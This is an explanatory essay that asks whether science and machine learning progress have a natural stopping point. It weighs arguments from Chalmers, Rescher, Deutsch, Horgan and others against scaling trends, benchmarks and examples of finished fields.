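# Does Machine Learning Progress Have an End? The Claim That Science Has No Natural Stopping Point

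## What the claim says

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program gets its abilities from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Most AI systems in use today, including chatbots and coding assistants, are products of machine learning. These systems have improved fast for more than a decade, and many people expect them to keep improving indefinitely. Some extrapolate from graphs of past progress. Others reason more generally that machine learning is a science and science has no natural stopping point. A natural stopping point is one where progress ends because of the subject itself, not because people choose to stop or something prevents them from continuing.

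That reasoning circulates as a common line of thought more than as any one author's thesis. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Scientific inquiry has no natural stopping point.
2. Machine learning advances by scientific and engineering discovery.
3. Continued discovery yields continued gains in capability, meaning what the systems can do.
4. Nothing marks human ability as a place where the gains end.

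Therefore, the conclusion goes, people should expect AI to become ever more capable.

The closest published argument to this claim is in the philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010). He calls a method of making intelligent systems extendible if people can easily improve the method to make more intelligent ones. Machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or let it run longer. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. If people reach human-level AI by an extendible method, AI above human level should follow soon after, and then AI far above it. This argument assumes much less than the four premises do. Science need not be endless for it to work, because, as Chalmers notes, a hundred or so further improvements of decent size would be enough.

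A plainer version relies on the field's record. It appears in *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that warns against building AI far beyond human ability. The writers describe how researchers solved problems that had held AI up for years, such as telling a cat from a car or beating a champion at the board game Go. They admit that nobody knows whether big obstacles remain, but they expect researchers to overcome any that do and to keep going "unless and until humanity steps in and forbids such research."

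### How a model gets its abilities

A language model starts out as a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, set more or less at random. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, engineers run an enormous body of text through it. At each step, the function assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. Pretraining consists entirely of repeating this step. After trillions of repetitions, the function can continue almost any text sensibly, which takes a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning.

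Researchers track this stage by the loss, the model's average prediction error on data it has not seen. The error on a fragment is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so it is 1 bit if the probability was one half and 3 bits if it was one eighth. Formulas called scaling laws describe how the loss falls as models, data and computation grow, toward a floor set by the randomness in the data.

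Pretraining makes a model good at continuing text, but not yet good at solving problems. For that, companies use reinforcement learning, in which they reward the model for good results on tasks. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, explains the idea through R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek took a model it already had, set it many hard problems, and trained it to do more of whatever had led to right answers and less of whatever had led to wrong ones. This second stage used to be small. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, reports that over the past year the later stages of training have started to match and overtake pretraining in compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. In the largest training runs, compute has grown about fourfold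 a year for a decade. Because of the shift toward later stages, outsiders can infer less than before about how good the finished model will be from the loss, which is a measure of prediction.

Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum and the test can no longer distinguish between them. To address this, they combine many benchmarks into one scale. The research group Epoch AI publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks.

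The ECI uses statistical methods from school exams, where examiners have long had to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using cases where several models took more than one of the same tests. A model scores higher if it does well on harder benchmarks. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the units by convention, giving 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, at its medium setting. A gain of 20 points therefore equals the gap between those two models, and the scale has no maximum.

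As of December 2026, AI models can do long, skilled tasks with little supervision. The Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working operating system, starting from an empty folder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics.

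### From discovery to capability

The argument shifts from inquiry, which produces knowledge about learning systems, to what those systems can do. Knowledge and capability usually rise together, but they don't have to. A proof that a certain kind of model can never solve a certain kind of problem would be a valuable discovery, but it wouldn't improve any model. AIXI is a real example. It is a mathematical description of an agent that does as well as possible on average across all computable tasks. Theorists have worked on it for two decades and know a lot about it, but no computer can run it. Genewein and colleagues, some of whom built the theory, concede that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

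Capability can also rise without much discovery if companies spend more on compute. Genewein and colleagues break the growth of the last decade into three yearly factors: chips give about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as many dollars, and better algorithms need about a third of the compute for the same result. These multiply to a little over 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". They stress that the estimates are rough, but on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, spending accounts for nearly two fifths of the growth. That share doesn't depend on whether science ever finishes, since a field can run out of money while most of its questions are still open.

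No one knows how capability scales with effective compute, either. If each further step in capability takes ten times the compute of the step before, then tenfold growth in compute each year produces one step a year. If capability is proportional to compute, it grows tenfold each year too. Genewein and colleagues think no definitive answer is possible at present, and allow for anything in between.

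*The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*, a September 2026 column in News India Times, raises a different objection. AI has done best in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, which all offer plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right answers, whereas cancer research depends on slow experiments on living bodies. The columnist reasons that people apply intelligence first where feedback is fastest, so the problems left over are the ones where extra intelligence helps least. This seems right as a warning about what AI will achieve in the world, and how soon. It does less to weaken the premise that discovery yields capability, because a model could become a far better biologist every year even if the experiments took just as long.

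The premise about human ability is better supported than the others. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had just recently happened to reach or come near the upper bound of possible intelligence. The research project AI Impacts (2022) knows of no reason to place human brains near the limit, and *Plenty of Room Above Us*, on the site Facing the Intelligence Explosion, describes human level as "a minor pit stop". The lack of a known reason is weak evidence on its own, but there are also positive reasons to expect AI to go further. An operator can copy a program along with everything it has learned, run it faster on better hardware and give it a larger working memory, none of which is possible with a person. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a plateau at or near human level is unlikely, at least for AI systems working in large groups.

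The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scale with humans at one point on it. He lists "Intelligence can be expanded without limit" among the assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI, and answers that intelligence has many dimensions, none of them infinite, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. The data partly support him. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the ECI's single number with four skills, because most humans score near-perfectly on abstract puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, and no single index can reproduce both orderings. The academic Ethan Mollick, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls even Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (AGI being artificial general intelligence).

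Chalmers anticipated Kelly's objection and has a decent reply. His argument works for any ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, as long as the other abilities people care about increase with it. That has to be checked one ability at a time. So Kelly's objection splits the conclusion into many smaller ones, some of which may be false, but doesn't refute it. The premise is also modest. It is only that progress doesn't end at the human level, which leaves open whether it ends somewhere higher.

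### Five ways progress could end

"Progress ends" can mean at least five different events. The table lists them alongside the obstacles in Chalmers's paper and the seven bottlenecks that Genewein and colleagues see between human-level AI and systems that outperform large organizations of experts.

| Ending | What happens | Chalmers | Genewein and colleagues | Natural stopping point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
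| Completion | The field answers its last question | – | – | Yes |
| Ceiling | Questions remain, but capability can go no higher | Limits in intelligence space | Abstraction barrier: systems that learn from human concepts may be unable to form new ones | Yes, if it holds for every method |
| Exhausted inputs | Data, chips, energy or money run short | Resource limitations | Data wall; resource demand grows too fast; too little reliable feedback on superhuman work | No |
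| Stall for want of ideas | Better systems are possible, but nobody finds the way to them | Failure of takeoff | Today's neural networks prove insufficient; research gets harder | Arguable |
| Decision to stop | People give up the work or forbid it | Disinclination; active prevention | Deliberate slowdown | No |

Some of the placements are debatable. Chalmers also lists diminishing returns, which slow progress but need not end it, and disasters, which could end any field. Neither list has an entry in the top row, completion, which would mean machine learning running out of questions. The claim that "science has no natural stopping point" most plainly rules out completion, so the opening premise, even if true, addresses a danger that hardly anyone was worried about.

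The usual reason for the premise that science has no natural stopping point is that there is always something more to find out. This doesn't rule out a ceiling on how good learning systems can get, because scientists could keep studying the systems forever after they had stopped improving. A defender could answer that such a ceiling would also be a natural stopping point, so the premise excludes it, but this makes the premise much stronger than the usual reason can support.

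People working in a field can easily confuse a stall with a ceiling. Carlini compares AI with the attempt to reach the Moon by building a tower. A tower has a ceiling, and so does a hot air balloon, though it goes much higher. Someone who has never thought of a rocket would take the balloon's limit for the limit of travel, when they are only missing an idea. He adds that known physical laws explain why towers and balloons can't reach the Moon, but that no such law is known for language models.

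The actual Moon programme is his example of progress that stopped well short of any limit. The US space agency NASA received 0.1 percent of the federal budget when it began in 1958. That share grew tenfold in three years and fourfold again in the next four. By the time astronauts landed in 1969, the share was already falling. It halved within five years of its peak and never recovered. An observer in 1965 who reasoned that rocket science had no natural stopping point would have been correct, but would have been badly wrong to expect lunar bases as a result. The programme's end was probably both an exhausted input and a decision to stop, since budgets run out when people decide not to renew them.

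Supporters of the broader argument mostly grant that people could choose to stop. Chalmers qualifies his conclusion with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to build better ones, and he thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. Prinz (2013), replying to him, points out that the forecast can be no more probable than the absence of defeaters. In November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and in the same post urged the industry to stop treating it as inevitable. A member of the US Congress responded by calling for a ban.

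### Three strengths of the claim

Someone who says that AI progress has no end may mean that no end exists, that no end is foreseeable, or that no slowdown is coming. People switch between these meanings, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Improvement can continue forever without passing a fixed limit, even a low one, as an example from Chalmers shows. Suppose each generation of AI is better than the last, first by 10 percent, then by 5 percent, then by 2.5 percent, with the gain halving each time. Every generation is followed by a better one, but the combined result (1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on) always stays less than 22 percent above the starting point.

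Progress with no upper limit can still slow down. If a system gains 10 points on some scale in the first year, 5 in the second, 3.3 in the third, and 10/*n* in year *n*, its total will eventually pass any number. But that total reaches only about 29 points after ten years, 52 after a hundred and 75 after a thousand. People living through the second century, when the system gains about 7 points, would call it stagnation.

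Some forecasters hold these mixed positions. In March 2025, Carlini saw no clear limit for language models but expected one anyway, with "no earthly idea what that limitation will be." He thought a five-year plateau and expert-level AI within three years were both possible, and argued for very wide error bars. No plateau has appeared in the 21 months since. In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam predicted in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI would progress faster than nearly any other technology, but calculated that the loop by which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The economist Noah Smith, who published the piece on his blog, was agnostic about the loop and expected the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way. It is just as coherent to believe that progress has a definite end but won't slow for decades, if the end is far enough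 off. Chalmers holds a similar view. He accepts that physics limits intelligence but doubts that humans are anywhere near the limit.

Whether there is "no slowdown" also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chalmers points out that if intelligence explodes on one scale, there will almost certainly be a rescaled version, perhaps its logarithm, on which it doesn't. The ECI is one such scale, and its units are a convention. Successive models' ECI scores could rise at a constant rate while each point required several times as much compute as the one before. An observer could then truthfully report either steady progress or steeply diminishing returns.

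## Whether science can run out of questions

Scientists who hear that their field might one day finish tend to reply that every answer raises new questions. Immanuel Kant made the same point in 1783, writing that every answer drawn from experience "begets a fresh question". This idea is the usual support for the premise that inquiry has no natural stopping point, and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher did much to develop it into an argument. In *Epistemology* (2003) he calls it the principle of question propagation, which holds that answering a scientific question always raises others that nobody has answered yet.

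### Rescher's argument from presuppositions

Every question takes something for granted. A person who asks for the half-life of californium (the time in which half of any sample of that element decays) already accepts that there is such an element and that atoms can decay. Rescher calls these background beliefs presuppositions. Written out, his argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can meaningfully ask a question only when they accept its presuppositions.
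2. Every answer adds something to what they accept.
3. Whatever it adds is a presupposition of at least one further question that they cannot yet answer.
4. Therefore no state of science answers every question that people can ask within it.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, so the argument depends mostly on the third, particularly the words "at least one", which come from the summary of his view in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*. A small change in that number can determine whether a field runs out of questions. Suppose a field has 100 open questions and each answer raises 0.9 new ones on average. Answering the first 100 leaves about 90, answering those leaves about 81, and the field runs out after roughly 1,000 answers. If each answer raises 1.1 new questions on average, the field will almost certainly never run out. Scientists in both fields could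 truthfully say that answers keep raising new questions, even though only the first field is expected to run out.

Rescher has two reasons for thinking that science will keep finding new questions. One is that discoveries bring new concepts. Rescher (2009), in *The Reach of Ignorance*, points out that Julius Caesar could not have known that his sword contained tungsten, however clever he was, because nobody yet had the concept. The other is that discoveries come from reaching new conditions, such as higher temperatures and pressures, stronger fields and faster particles. He thinks it would be bizarre if all of nature's significant phenomena lay in the small region that people can already reach. A more powerful instrument produces data that the current theory doesn't fit, theorists repair or replace the theory, and experimenters test the new one. The second reason seems better because it gives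 the questions a source outside the logic of asking, though it also makes the supply of questions depend on somebody paying for the next instrument.

Answers can also eliminate questions. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether, and they asked what it was made of and how it moved. Later physicists gave up the aether and dropped those questions. Physicists who accept quantum theory have likewise stopped asking why one californium atom decayed after 32.53 days instead of a day or two later. The number of open questions therefore depends on how many are added and how many are removed, and the principle describes only the additions.

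In a hypothetical example from Rescher, science has 100 questions on its agenda with half of them open, then 1,000 with a quarter open, then 10,000 with an eighth open. The share of open questions falls from 50 to 12.5 percent while their number rises from 50 to 1,250. It would be correct to say both that science is closing in on completeness and that it has never had so much left to do.

Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, also concedes that a body of science could answer every question it allows people to ask, if they had so little imagination that they asked only easy ones. This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion. He adds that it could never really happen, because question propagation rules it out, but that reply won't persuade anyone who doubts the principle, since a science with no open questions would be a counterexample to it.

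His fallback position is stronger. He argues that even if science did finish, nobody could establish that it had. Geologists can estimate how much gold is still in the ground because they know the size of the Earth, but nobody knows how much there is to know. Even if scientists had no reason to think their theories would change, that wouldn't give them a reason to think the theories would stay the same. A science that had stopped might have nothing left to discover, or its practitioners might just be unable to go further. Confusing the two is the same mistake as confusing a ceiling with a stall in Carlini's story of the balloon and the Moon, applied to knowledge as a whole. The argument is good, but it doesn't establish as much as the claim about AI needs, because inquiry could be over even if people could never be sure that it was.

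### Deutsch's argument from explanations

The physicist David Deutsch (2011) reaches a more hopeful conclusion in *The Beginning of Infinity* by starting from explanations instead of questions. Good explanations solve problems beyond the ones people invented them for, a property he calls reach. For example, the tilt of the Earth's axis explains why Greece has winters. It also explains why Australia has its winter in July, and why any planet with a tilted axis should have seasons, including planets no astronomer has seen. Deutsch holds that only the laws of physics limit the reach of explanations.

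The core of the case is David Deutsch's claim, quoted in the Fallible Pieces Substack essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, that anything "not forbidden by laws of nature is achievable, given the right knowledge". Deutsch argues that if no amount of knowledge could ever bring about some physical change, that permanent failure would be a regularity in nature. Regularities have explanations, and the explanation would be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so a law would forbid the change. His example in *The Beginning of Infinity* is a simple nuclear fusion reactor. Nobody could build one when he wrote, but physicists were confident that no law prevented it, so he concluded that all they lacked was the knowledge of how to do it.

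The second half of the case is that people get the right knowledge by proposing an explanation, criticising and testing it, and replacing it with a better one. Because people are fallible, every explanation can be improved, and there is no last one. The journalist John Horgan's review of the book, which he reposted as *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch* (2025), lists the end points that Deutsch rejects: a theory of everything, a perfect society, a work of art that nobody could surpass, and even Buddhist enlightenment. Deutsch thinks the greatest threat to progress is the belief that people have reached, or could reach, a final answer.

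One could object that this is a tautology, since it seems to say only that people can solve a problem if they know how. The Fallible Pieces essay raises this objection and answers that the claim has content because it denies that there are barriers. That's fair, because someone who thought nature contained achievable-looking things that no knowledge could ever achieve would really disagree with Deutsch. But the essay also stresses that Deutsch doesn't guarantee success, since on his view people can solve their problems but may still fail to. The astronomer Martin Rees has replied that some of the right knowledge may be too much for human brains.

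Two further gaps matter more for forecasting. First, Deutsch's division ignores cost and time, so a change that would take ten thousand years of research at ruinous cost counts as "achievable" just as much as one that will take a month. Second, it doesn't specify where the laws of nature set limits. Everything in Deutsch's argument could still be true if some law or theorem capped what any learning system could do at a fairly low level. He gives a useful reason to expect no limits except those set by such laws, but predicting how far AI can go still requires finding out what those limits are.

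### Horgan's case that the great discoveries are behind us

Horgan is the best-known opponent of endless science. His 1996 book *The End of Science* caused an uproar, and he restated its case a year later in *Why I Think Science Is Ending* (1997). He argues that scientists have already mapped physical reality from quarks to galaxies and pieced together its history from the big bang to human beings. He believes that both the map and the history are essentially true. If so, they will hold up as well in 1,000 years as they do now, and nobody can make those discoveries again. Future research may bring "no more great revelations or revolutions", only details, applications and ironic science, his term for speculation that no experiment can settle. His main example is superstring theory, which describes all matter as tiny vibrating strings. To look at strings directly, physicists would need an accelerator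 1,000 light years around, while the solar system is one light day around.

Horgan lists other limits: politicians are stingy, relativity rules out travel faster than light, chaos makes many systems unpredictable, and evolution shaped human brains for breeding, not physics. He still considers past success by far the greatest barrier. His thesis is about depth, and he later supplied a measure of it that he admits the book lacked. He counts a fact or theory as fundamental in proportion to how widely it applies in space and time. Quantum mechanics applies everywhere and always, as far as anyone knows, while biology applies to one planet over the past 3.5 billion years.

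He reports that nine times out of ten, people reply that physicists thought the same a hundred years ago, just before relativity and quantum mechanics. He disputes this history, saying that physicists in the 1890s were still arguing about whether atoms exist, and that no American patent official ever resigned because there was nothing left to invent. (Rescher, who takes the other side of the dispute, also calls the patent story apocryphal.) More importantly, he objects to the inference behind the anecdote. Modern science is a few hundred years old and made its most spectacular discoveries in the last hundred. People born into that period assume fast progress is permanent, when it may be a fluke of unusual social, intellectual and political conditions.

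This is a sound objection to anyone who argues from the record alone that science is endless, but it does not show that science is ending. If a few centuries of progress are too short a record to predict more progress, they are also too short to predict its end, so Horgan must rely on his claim that the map is nearly complete.

Horgan accepts the principle of question propagation, that answers always raise new questions. But he says the new questions are either minor and answerable, such as whether human ancestors first walked upright three or four million years ago, or profound and unanswerable, such as why the big bang happened. Science could therefore have open questions forever and make no more great discoveries. This argument requires that no question be both profound and answerable, which Horgan supports by going through the profound questions he can think of and finding each one out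 of reach.

Rescher's point about Caesar's sword damages Horgan's argument. If great discoveries bring their own concepts, then nobody today can put into words the profound, answerable questions of the next century. People at any date who looked through the questions they could think of would tend to find the same two sorts that Horgan found. His survey would therefore have come out much the same whether or not more great discoveries were coming, though this doesn't prove that they are.

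Horgan responds to talk of future scientific revolutions by arguing that they have become rare. Particle physics still rests on quantum mechanics, and modern genetics strengthened Darwin's theory instead of overturning it. If science discovers truths rather than inventing them, all the great shifts may be in the past. Rescher draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He argues that every generation has found its predecessors badly mistaken, and that the present one should expect its successors to find it mistaken too. Both are generalising from a short record. Physics offers one specific reason to side with Rescher, because quantum theory and general relativity are inconsistent with each other, so at least one part of the picture Horgan defends needs revising. Deutsch thinks people can unify the two theories, but Horgan would say that the experiments needed are out of reach.

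Other critics said Horgan lacked imagination (*Newsweek*) or that his thesis was itself untestable (*The Economist*). He replied that television and advertising make great breakthroughs all too easy to imagine, and that a forecast about human culture can only be an educated guess. Deutsch went further and associated the thesis with "dogmatism, stagnation and tyranny". This is more abuse than argument, though it follows from his view that believing in final answers stops progress.

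The biologist and philosopher Massimo Pigliucci is a more sympathetic critic. In *Is Science Going To End?* (2008), he reports asking scientific colleagues that question over the previous few years. Nearly all of them said no, usually because each answer generates new questions. He doubts that this is a finding and suspects that scientists cannot conceive of their work ending. Sometimes, he writes, "we settle a question and that's that". He thinks Horgan's book is ahead of its time and expects centuries of successful science before science ends.

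#### Science done by machines

The 1996 book considered whether machines could take over. Its last full chapter, "Scientific Theology, or The End of Machine Science", discusses people such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Freeman Dyson, who imagined intelligence spreading and continuing to think long after the human era. Horgan treated these visions as closer to religion than to forecasting. In the 1997 essay, computers appear only as tools. He grants that faster computers will improve weather predictions, but regards that as engineering, where a model has to work but doesn't have to be true.

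Machines would weaken some parts of his case but not others. The limits of a brain that evolved for reproduction wouldn't apply to a machine, and an AI that did research cheaply would make limited public funding matter less. But if the great truths are finite in number and mostly known, few would be left for a machine to discover, and it would still need a giant accelerator to observe the strings proposed by string theory.

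#### What has happened since 1996

Horgan ended his essay by hoping that someone would prove him wrong with a discovery as important as natural selection, quantum mechanics or the expansion of the universe. In 1998 two teams of astronomers, measuring the light of distant exploding stars, found that the expansion is speeding up. Cosmologists call the cause dark energy and don't know what it is. By Horgan's own measure this is a fundamental discovery, since it applies to the whole universe, and it raised a deep question that few people had been asking. But Horgan can reasonably answer that the discovery fits within the existing framework, because cosmologists can describe the acceleration with a term that Einstein added to his equations of gravity in 1917.

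Much of the rest of physics since then fits Horgan's forecast. The 1998 discovery that neutrinos change type, and so have mass, required a change to the standard theory of particles. But the two most celebrated results of the following decades, the Higgs boson in 2012 and gravitational waves in 2015, confirmed predictions from 1964 and 1916. As Horgan expected, physicists have had surprises in these 30 years but no new framework. The same would be true of most 30-year periods, since physicists worked within Newton's framework for more than two centuries before Einstein replaced it.

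His predictions about applied science have held up worse. He accepted that it had much further to go than pure science but thought its limits were becoming apparent, citing fusion power, ageing and cancer as evidence. He wrote that overall cancer mortality had stayed pretty much flat for 50 years. The American death rate from cancer has since fallen to about a third below its 1991 peak. In December 2022 a US laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, although the lasers drew far more than that from the grid. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, and ageing remains unsolved.

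Horgan has changed his view a little. In 1997 he suspected that brain research would never produce a great unified theory of the mind. In the Deutsch review, which he wrote in 2011 and edited for republication in 2025, he is "more upbeat" about neuroscience and thinks it could yield revolutionary discoveries. He still disagrees with Deutsch that science has no limits, and he blames the stall in physics on the cost of accelerators.

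The difference between pure and applied science matters for the argument about AI. To keep improving AI, researchers need better ways of building learning systems, not another theory as deep as quantum mechanics. That work is mostly applied science, where Horgan conceded that there was far to go.

### Fields that finished something

Rescher accepts that some subjects can be completed. There was a limited amount to know about the contents of Boston's 1995 telephone directory, and geographers could measure the Earth's surface before they had explored all of it. He denies that the same is true of natural science at the level of general laws. His claim can be tested against three finished jobs, each of which finished in a different way.

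The first is the mapping of coastlines. Explorers wanted to know what land there was and where. Satellites have now photographed every coast on Earth, and no unknown continent is left to find. But a coast has no definite length. The coast of Great Britain is about 2,800 kilometres long when measured with a 100-kilometre ruler and about 3,400 with a 50-kilometre ruler, because the shorter ruler follows bays that the longer one cuts across. The total keeps growing as the ruler shrinks. A surveyor could therefore refine the map forever, but after a certain point hardly anyone would pay for the refinements, and the work that made exploration exciting is already over.

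The naturally occurring elements are a harder case for Rescher, because they belong to natural science proper. Nineteenth-century chemists could not know how many elements were missing. Then in 1913 the physicist Henry Moseley used X-rays to show that each element has its own whole number, the electric charge of its nucleus. There is no whole number between 42 and 43, so chemists could count the gaps in the list. By 1945 they had filled the last gap below uranium, number 92, though they made some of the missing elements artificially before anyone found traces of them in nature. A theory had let scientists measure the size of the unknown in advance. Rescher could answer that the theory might be wrong, but it is hard to imagine a revision that would make room for a new element between carbon and nitrogen.

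Chemists kept working after 1945. They and physicists have since made elements up to number 118, and the known elements can form more compounds than anyone will ever make. Listing the elements answered one question within chemistry and gave chemists a fixed set to build compounds from.

The third case comes from mathematics, where a proof can show that a list is complete. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that can be combined and undone. All finite groups are built from finite simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. After decades of work, mathematicians found that every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and it had a serious gap that specialists closed only in 2004. A computer-checked version followed in October 2026.

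Mathematicians have settled which finite simple groups exist, but the search for them also produced a strange puzzle. In 1978 John McKay noticed that the number 196,883, which comes from the largest of the 26 exceptions, is one less than a number that appears in an apparently unrelated part of number theory. Explaining the coincidence took until 1992 and opened a new subject, an example of question propagation in a field that completed its main task.

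A similar thing happened in biology. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued in 1969 that genetics was a bounded science and had nearly reached its goal of understanding how organisms pass on hereditary information. He was roughly right that the goal was close. But within ten years researchers had learned to read long stretches of DNA quickly, and within 35 they had read nearly all of the human genome, so geneticists found new goals and the field grew enormously. In all four cases people finished a task but not the science around it. This mostly supports Rescher, though it also suggests that whether a field counts as continuing depends partly on which new questions people decide to file under the old name.

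### Whether a final theory would end physics

A final theory, in the usual sense, would be a single set of laws that covers all particles and forces and has no deeper laws beneath it. Pigliucci thinks that the search for one has an end, but finds it more realistic that people will stop well short of it, because human minds evolved for survival and not for solving deep mysteries. He compares the search for ever smaller constituents of matter to opening Russian dolls, and says that no physicist thinks the game can go on forever. (Rescher would say that no one could ever be sure of having opened the last doll.)

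Finding such a theory would end the search for basic laws, but whether it would end physics depends on how much of physics consists of that search. Some of Horgan's critics compare science to chess, in which a few simple rules allow a practically unlimited number of games, and he grants that the comparison has some validity. For example, some metals superconduct, meaning they lose all electrical resistance, when they get cold enough. Physicists had the basic equation for the electrons in a metal by 1926 but didn't manage to explain superconductivity from it until 1957. In 1986 researchers found materials that superconduct at much higher temperatures, and physicists still disagree about why. Physicists don't expect the explanation to need new basic laws. Horgan counts this kind of work among the details, but a physicist who has spent a career on it could reasonably call it physics.

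Deutsch argues that a final theory would not end explanation, because small-scale processes produce larger phenomena, such as minds and ideas, that people can understand only through concepts that apply at the larger scale. A complete theory of particles would not explain why an idea spread through a country, even if it correctly described every particle there.

Machine learning is an extreme case of the chess comparison, because people have known its basic rules from the beginning. Engineers wrote the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training, and they can state exactly which calculations a finished model performs on each input. But they can't tell from these rules what a model will be able to do, or which change to its training would make it better. Almost everything researchers in the field want to know concerns the consequences of rules they already have. A field like this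 can't end the way Horgan thinks physics is ending, by running out of basic laws to discover, though it could still run out of valuable consequences to find.

### Endless questions and limited value

Pigliucci argues that the number of interesting questions about nature must be finite, and even fairly small, because nobody wants a complete catalogue of every object in the universe. This is weak as an argument about number, since people could find infinitely many questions interesting without being interested in everything. It works better as an argument about value, because question propagation concerns only the number of questions, and an endless supply of them can still have very little total value.

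Science can keep producing discoveries forever even if their total value stays below some limit. Suppose that scientists make discoveries without end, and that each has a definite value. The table shows their total value under three assumptions about how the value changes from one discovery to the next.

| Worth of successive discoveries | Total after 10 | Total after 1,000 | Total after 1,000,000 |
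|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on | 0.999 | Just under 1 | Just under 1 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on | 2.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| 1, 1, 1, and so on | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The total value in the first row has a fixed limit, as in Chalmers's example of AI generations whose gains halve each time. The total in the second row has no limit, but the first 750 or so discoveries account for half the value of the first million. Doubling that total from 14.4 to 28.8 would take about 1.8 trillion discoveries. Only the third row matches what people usually mean by endless discovery.

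The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that science belonged in one of the first two rows. Rescher quotes him as saying that additions to knowledge are "of less and less worth" as an investigation goes on. Peirce's example was the chemist William Wollaston, who made very important discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, while a thousand later chemists with elaborate equipment could not match them. Horgan holds much the same view and thinks the period of such important discoveries ended in the twentieth century.

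Rescher argues for something like the third row. He says that big advances replace a whole framework instead of adding another decimal place, and that a very small effect can lead to such an advance. The experiments that tested for the Earth's motion through the aether looked for a tiny shift in a pattern of light, and their failure to find it became part of the case for special relativity. He concludes that each major stage of science has been about as important as the last, although he also holds, in his law of diminishing returns, that each takes more resources to reach.

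His example shows that nobody can judge the worth of a discovery from the size of the effect. His claim of equal importance is less well supported, because he has no way to measure importance, and choosing revolutions in hindsight guarantees a list of important discoveries. A discovery's importance also depends on the purpose. Special relativity changed what physicists believe about space and time, while engineers went on designing bridges with Newton's laws.

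In machine learning, the worth of a discovery can be measured at least roughly by how much capability it adds. A researcher could in principle list the field's discoveries in order and see whether the gains are holding steady or shrinking, and if shrinking, how fast. The number of open questions wouldn't show this, since even in the first row there is always another discovery to make.

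## Whether some answers are out of reach

Even if discoveries never run out, people may be unable to make them. A question can be out of reach because somebody has proved that no method answers it, because everybody who has tried has failed, or because human brains aren't good enough. Only a proof applies to every possible mind, because someone could still succeed where others have failed, and a machine may not have the limits of a human brain.

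### What Gödel and Turing proved

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no one set of axioms, the starting assumptions from which mathematicians prove everything else, can settle every question about whole numbers. His theorem applies to any axioms that are consistent (no contradiction follows from them), cover basic arithmetic, and can be listed by a computer. Gödel showed how to write, for any such axioms, a statement about numbers that is true exactly when the axioms don't prove it. If the axioms proved the statement, it would be false. So as long as the axioms prove only truths, the statement is true and they can't prove it.

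Mathematicians can take a statement that their axioms can't prove and add it as a new axiom. The enlarged set then has an unprovable statement of its own, and the same happens each time they add another. Gödel's theorem therefore comes closer to showing that nobody can finish mathematics than that mathematicians will have to stop.

In a related result from 1936, Alan Turing proved that no single test can determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. If such a test existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the test to its own code and then does the opposite of what the test predicts, so the test would be wrong about that program. Many tests still work for many programs, and engineers routinely prove that a particular piece of software will finish.

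AI has recently helped show how early these limits begin. The Busy Beaver number BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that a simple computer with *n* internal states can take before halting. BB(5) is 47,176,870. In *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* and earlier posts on the same page, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) follows the search for values that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle. He and Adam Yedidia found the first, BB(8000), in 2016. In October 2026 Jeffrey Ketchersid lowered this to BB(335) with the help of Claude agents, and Elliot Glazer soon reached BB(230).

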